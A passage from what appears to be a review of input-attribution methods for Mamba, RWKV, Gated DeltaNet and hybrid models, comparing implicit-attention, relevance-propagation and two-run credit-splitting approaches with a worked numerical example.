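They tested the approximate version on a task where the model must copy a sequence, so the relevant input for each output is known. On Mamba-2, their best variant identified it with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for an earlier method that interprets Mamba's recurrence as a form of attention. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends that interpretation to the recurrent models RWKV and Griffin, but omits the intercepts that are so important in GCD.

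Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapted layer-wise relevance propagation instead. They treat $A_i$ and $B_i$ as constants, so the words that set these gates get no credit for doing so. Where Mamba multiplies the recurrent layer's output by a further gate, they give each factor half the credit. Splitting credit equally did badly as a general rule for LSTM gates in the addition test, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that it worked better for this one product than giving all the credit to one factor.

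The most recent of these methods returns to the idea of averaging over orders. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, run a model twice, once on the original text and once with the words under study replaced by end-of-sequence marks. They then divide the change in the response's log-probability among those words. If an attention weight changes by $\Delta P$ and a value by $\Delta V$, the change in their product is:

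$$\Delta(PV) = \bar{P}\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar{V}$$

The bars denote averages over the two runs. Suppose the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value from 0 to 1. The product rises by 0.8, of which 0.5 is credited to the value and 0.3 to the weight. CD-T's 2024 rule would credit all 0.8 to the value. The difference matters when a passage names both a playwright and a composer and the question asks about "the author of the play". The names supply the possible answers, but the question determines which one the model should retrieve.

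The method also covers Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that some current models combine with attention. On Qwen3.5-9B, which has both, it did better than the earlier method FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion measure and on 12 by another. Unlike CD's scores, its scores add up to a difference between two outputs that the model actually produces, but they depend on what replaces the missing words.
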